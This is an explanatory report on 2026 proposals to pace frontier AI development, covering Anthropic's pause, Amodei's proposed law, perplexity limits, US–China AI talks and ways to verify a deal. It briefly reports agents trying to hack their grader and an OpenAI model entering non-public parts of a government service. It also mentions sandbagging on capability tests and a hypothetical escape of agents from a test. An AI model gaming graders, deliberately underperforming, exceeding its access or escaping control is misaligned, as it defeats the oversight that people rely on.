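Some readers suspected that the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounded. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. Evaluators could settle the question by checking what the company was using its chips for, and Anthropic has embedded staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture who might be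 able to do this.

Safety campaigners wanted much more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut in November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. It also reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

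### A waiting period before AI builds better AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Officials could block both the release and the internal training of a model, and companies whose models passed certain capability thresholds would have to show matching improvements in safety. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies could use for AI research, but preferred thresholds because a company that makes its model safe can resume sooner, which gives it a reason to develop better safeguards.

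The call's most novel proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. The company could still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The wait would let researchers find out whether the model is trustworthy before it influences its successors, which might otherwise inherit its faults.

A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as development speeds up. If a company takes six months between model generations, a 60-day wait makes each cycle about a third longer at most. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, the same wait nearly doubles it. Anthropic's 14-day trial would add about 8% to the six-month cycle and 23% to the two-month one. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Companies might also divide a large improvement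 into many small ones to avoid the rule, so the law would need a good definition of "significantly stronger".

The midterm elections made a federal law more likely. Many voters had turned against AI and data centres, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that regulating AI would be a priority if his party won a majority. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, the opposite of what the White House has sought. He also wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

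The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both positions and agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its policy of staying at the frontier so that other companies copy its safety practices. The policy encourages rivals to compete on capability as well as safety, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leading company has more influence over the others, and that rivals often adopt a safety practice after losing job candidates who preferred Anthropic because of it. This evidence would be stronger if rivals also copied the most burdensome practices, such as delaying training. The next few months should therefore provide a better test of the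 policy than its past successes.

### Measuring how fast AI is improving

Any limit on AI progress requires a way to measure it. OpenAI has a new measure of ability called *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with it in his second essay.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

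perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability were one in two, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies might agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had passed a set of safety tests.

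Perplexity has advantages over an ordinary exam. A model can't run out of harder questions in the same way, and the company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone uses the model. If perplexity fell faster from one model to the next, that could also show that progress had sped up, but not how much more useful the models had become.

But perplexity doesn't measure some of what makes a model capable, and companies could manipulate it. Two models could predict text equally well while one was far better at hacking, because it had received more reinforcement learning after pretraining. A company might worsen its score by training its model without the kinds of text that the test contains.

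A limit on perplexity alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. Reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous because it rewards them for getting good marks from a grader, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack their grader. A workable limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research without people. These tests are easier for a company to fail on purpose, so someone outside the company would need to run them on the model itself.

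## The Trump–Xi summit and proposals for a deal with China

The last step in Amodei's plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xi and Trump agreed that their governments would discuss AI and warn each other about AI incidents, but they did not agree to any slowdown.

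### What the two governments announced

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this passage beside the Chinese version, which is almost identical except for what it calls the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing continued to call it AI.

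China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) contains three sentences on AI. Neither the list nor the White House's sentences on AI include a limit on AI development, inspections or a change to American chip controls. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI system caused a military accident.

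Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out export controls made it easier to agree on alerts, but it also meant that the US could not offer to loosen them, which was the easiest offer it could make to China in return for slowing down.

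The AI talks took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, and were the first to do so, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round before Biden left office. Regular meetings would therefore be some progress. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that contacts between officials and between the armed forces could make relations more durable than a friendship between two leaders would.

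### A warning channel without a threshold

On 3 October, a week after the summit, America still planned to propose the incident channel, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). In early November Bessent said the two sides were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

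EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will answer the line, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. It is unclear whether America would have to tell China about an incident like that, or only about one that affected Chinese computers.

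Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, the company's engineers would see hostile traffic coming from the United States. Washington could call to explain that nobody had ordered it, but it would say the same if it really were attacking. The warning would be more believable if it included details the engineers could check at once, such as the addresses the agents were using and when their developer would shut them down.

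A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing may be more willing to accept a warning about software than a call during a military quarrel, but a software problem could easily arise during such a quarrel.

### Shenzhen and the nuclear precedent

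Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. They talked for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the separate AI talks due that month.

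The new result was a promise about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said on American television that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second version would still allow a ship's defences to fire at an incoming missile without human approval, or a commander to approve a whole campaign and leave the choice of each target to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

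The main precedent is from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their official accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen promise covers more kinds of force, but so far the evidence for it is mostly Bessent's account.

The Lima understanding shows that the two countries can agree on a limit on AI even while they compete. This limit was easy to accept because neither leader wanted to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up a weapon, a customer or a month of research, so there was little temptation to cheat and no need for inspections. But a pacing agreement would require each country to hold back something it wants.

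The Shenzhen meeting didn't bring such an agreement closer. Three days earlier, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls could strain relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

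### What Beijing says about slowing down

At first, both governments treated the call to slow down as a trick to help the other side. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to keep America ahead.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Three Chinese researchers gave similar opinions to the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead and keep chips from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who studies robotics in Shenzhen,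 said that a company stops being an ordinary business once people believe its technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation.

Xiang's objection is fair, because Amodei does want democracies to stay ahead and a Chinese official has no reason to see that as a neutral safety measure. But the ministry was wrong to treat the essay as American policy, since Trump had rejected it. A state newspaper chose which researchers to quote, so we can't tell from these three what Chinese scientists think in general.

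*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, took the dangers much more seriously. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit Beijing to anything, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders regard such risks as an American invention.

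Beijing is also seeking more control over AI exports. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

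These rules serve China's own interests, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. They could still help with an agreement, because a government has to know what its companies have built before it can promise to limit it. The exemption would be a problem for any deal meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

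### How China could accept a limit

For countries, as for companies, the kind of limit decides whether a slowdown favours the leader. Suppose America is eight months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same pace. After a year the results would be:

| Arrangement | America's remaining advantage, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|
| No deal | 8 |
| No deal, and tighter controls cut China's pace by a fifth | 10.4 |
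| Both countries go at half pace | 8 |
| Both stop at a ceiling four months above America's present best | 0 |

At half pace, China would need 16 months to reach today's best American model, instead of eight. Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind.

Under a ceiling on model capability, America would reach the limit after four months and China after 12. Both would then wait until they agreed on safeguards for going higher. China could accept this more easily, but America would give up its lead in capability.

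America would keep some advantages. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, it has six to 12 times as much computing power as China. That would let it run many more copies of equally good models and use them in more offices, laboratories and military headquarters. China could use its own models in its much larger manufacturing industry. If winning means getting the most use out of AI, both governments might be able to tell their people that they were still ahead.

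China might also accept some disadvantage to avoid an accident. But it would have to believe that the danger was real and that America wouldn't use the slowdown to build something in secret.

### Using the threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay for Lawfare, the law professor Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that America must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

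America can most easily restrict China's trade in computing power: imported chips, parts for chip factories and rented data centres abroad. Under a bargain, both countries could agree to keep their models below a set limit and let inspectors check. In return, America would suspend some of its restrictions, such as those on renting chips, and promise not to add others while China complies. If China refused or cheated, America would tighten all of its restrictions.

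Each side would gain something by cheating. China could use the extra chips to train a stronger model in secret and overtake America while America waited at the ceiling. America could keep a stronger model inside one of its companies and use it for research or hacking while China believed the two countries were level. American cheating would probably be easier to spot, because some employees of American companies resign in public and journalists report on those companies, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk prison.

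Bessent's experience gives the proposal some support. In June, a month after the two countries agreed to hold AI talks, he said that China was willing to talk because America was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If that is right, pressure can bring Beijing to negotiate. But an American official has an obvious reason to believe this, and the Qiushi essay suggests that fear of AI itself may also motivate Beijing.

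A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. The United States already has controls on China, and it tightened them in November without publicly offering to relax them in exchange for an agreement to pace AI development. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would continue whatever they did. For the threat to work, Washington would need to name specific controls it would lift, and Congress would have to not reimpose them.

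China can also restrict exports that the US needs. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the White House was still trying to restore normal supplies in September. If the US threatened China's chip supply, American factories could therefore lose access to these materials.

The value of the offer is also uncertain. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, though he thought China was many years behind. If those efforts succeed, American leverage will shrink, which gives the US a reason to offer a deal soon and Beijing a reason to wait.

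### A deal limited to safety

Bessent outlined a narrower plan in the November speech. The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other about serious incidents, but neither would commit to slowing AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

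Each country would test its strongest models for abilities such as hacking and designing biological weapons, using methods that the other had seen. Each would also tell the other if a model escaped from a test or if criminals stole one. Both would benefit because an escaped AI agent or an engineered disease could cross borders.

A country could cheat by skipping the tests or hiding an embarrassing accident at one of its companies. It would gain less from this than from breaking a pacing deal, since hiding an accident doesn't produce a better model. It might also use the exchange to learn about its rival's weaknesses. A test that reveals how to make a model help with an attack is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the two sides would have to share some methods and keep others secret.

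The victims would notice some hidden incidents. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company, the company's records might show where the agent came from. An escape that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory would probably remain secret unless inspectors or informants in China reported it.

Such a deal would be worth having, but it would do little about a race between companies. A laboratory could test its model as agreed, find a dangerous fault and release the model anyway. A rule that neither country releases a model that fails a particular test would fix part of this problem. It would also be easier to accept than a ceiling on development, because it wouldn't determine which country was ahead.

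### Counting chips, watching buildings and sending inspectors

A pacing agreement needs much better evidence than an agreement to share warnings does. Three methods could provide it, and each would cover some of the gaps in the others.

*Chip counts* would start at the factories. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the fast memory they need, so inspectors could count the chips leaving each factory and record their serial numbers. Owners would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those locations. The count would mainly miss chips bought before it began, smuggled chips, and chips from Chinese factories that no foreigner has inspected.

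Small errors in the count could matter. The largest smuggling case that Alperovitch described to Congress involved enough money to buy about 62,000 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40% of that. At that rate, 62,000 of them could do about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 100 days, around ten times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. That is probably less than the largest training runs of 2026, but enough for a serious secret project.

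*Data-centre monitoring* would make such a project harder to hide. A site with 62,000 H100s needs about 85 megawatts of electricity, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images can show the equipment that removes the heat, and meters on the power lines could show how heavily the site was being used. But estimates made from outside a site are rough, as the one for Huawei's Horinger site showed.

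Monitors also need to know what the chips are doing. In ordinary pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data as they adjust one model. Chips answering customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Equipment that measured the traffic between groups of chips could therefore help distinguish pretraining from customer use without reading the data. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers, so a country could present part of a training run as a chatbot service.

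Inspectors inside the laboratories could see much more. A company could save copies of its model at regular points during training, along with records of the data it used. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each produced the next saved copy. This could catch false records, but it couldn't reveal a separate training run in a building that the company hadn't declared.

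Random visits help with that. If each visit to a suspicious site had a 30% chance of finding a violation, and the visits were independent, six visits would have an 88% chance of finding it. Each government would have to accept visits to sites its rival chose, including some that did military work.

The biggest obstacle to inspections is the risk of spying. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, wouldn't want Chinese inspectors near its model weights, and Chinese companies would feel the same about American inspectors. The two countries could use inspectors from other countries, or equipment that both had examined and that reported only whether a site was within the limits. Each would still worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Building and testing it would take time, which is one reason to start before the two countries agree on limits.

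### Whether any deal could hold

Past agreements give sceptics reason to doubt a deal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and went on to run an enormous secret biological weapons programme. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China wouldn't hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer attacks for a time, but American officials later accused China of starting again. That case fits the complaint of NIPP, the Virginia think tank, that Beijing complies selectively. The temptation to cheat on an AI deal would be greater still if the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other.

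Agreements with intrusive inspections have done better. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory and check what came out of it. In the three years after the treaty took effect, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. It lasted more than three decades, until it collapsed in 2019 after Washington accused Russia of breaking it. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because researchers can improve a model with better methods, which inspectors can't count, as well as with more chips.

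However, a deal only has to let each country detect cheating in time to respond, not make cheating impossible. Suppose both countries are developing AI at half their normal pace and America has five months of lead to spare. If China secretly returned to its normal pace, it would gain half a month every month, so America would have ten months to notice. But if China used AI to go at three times its normal pace, it would gain two and a half months every month, and America would have only two months to notice. Inspections that are fast enough today could therefore be too slow once AI does most of the research.

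A ceiling would leave America less room for error, because it would let China draw level. America would need to discover a secret Chinese project almost as soon as it began, or keep enough chips and researchers ready to catch up quickly. China would want the same protection against a secret American project. Governments would probably accept a ceiling only after simpler inspections had worked for a while.

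Other countries and private groups could also break a limit that America and China respected. For now, most of them lack the tens of thousands of chips they would need, and the two powers could refuse to supply chips to anyone who didn't accept the same rules. But better training methods will reduce the number of chips needed, and anyone can build on an open-weight model.

Domestic politics may be as difficult as verification. Trump opposes global rules, and a later president could abandon whatever he signed. Xi doesn't face elections, but he would have to persuade officials who have heard for years that America wants to contain China. A limited agreement would require little of either country and would at least let each find out whether the other keeps its word, for example by answering the first call on the incident line and sending details that engineers can check.
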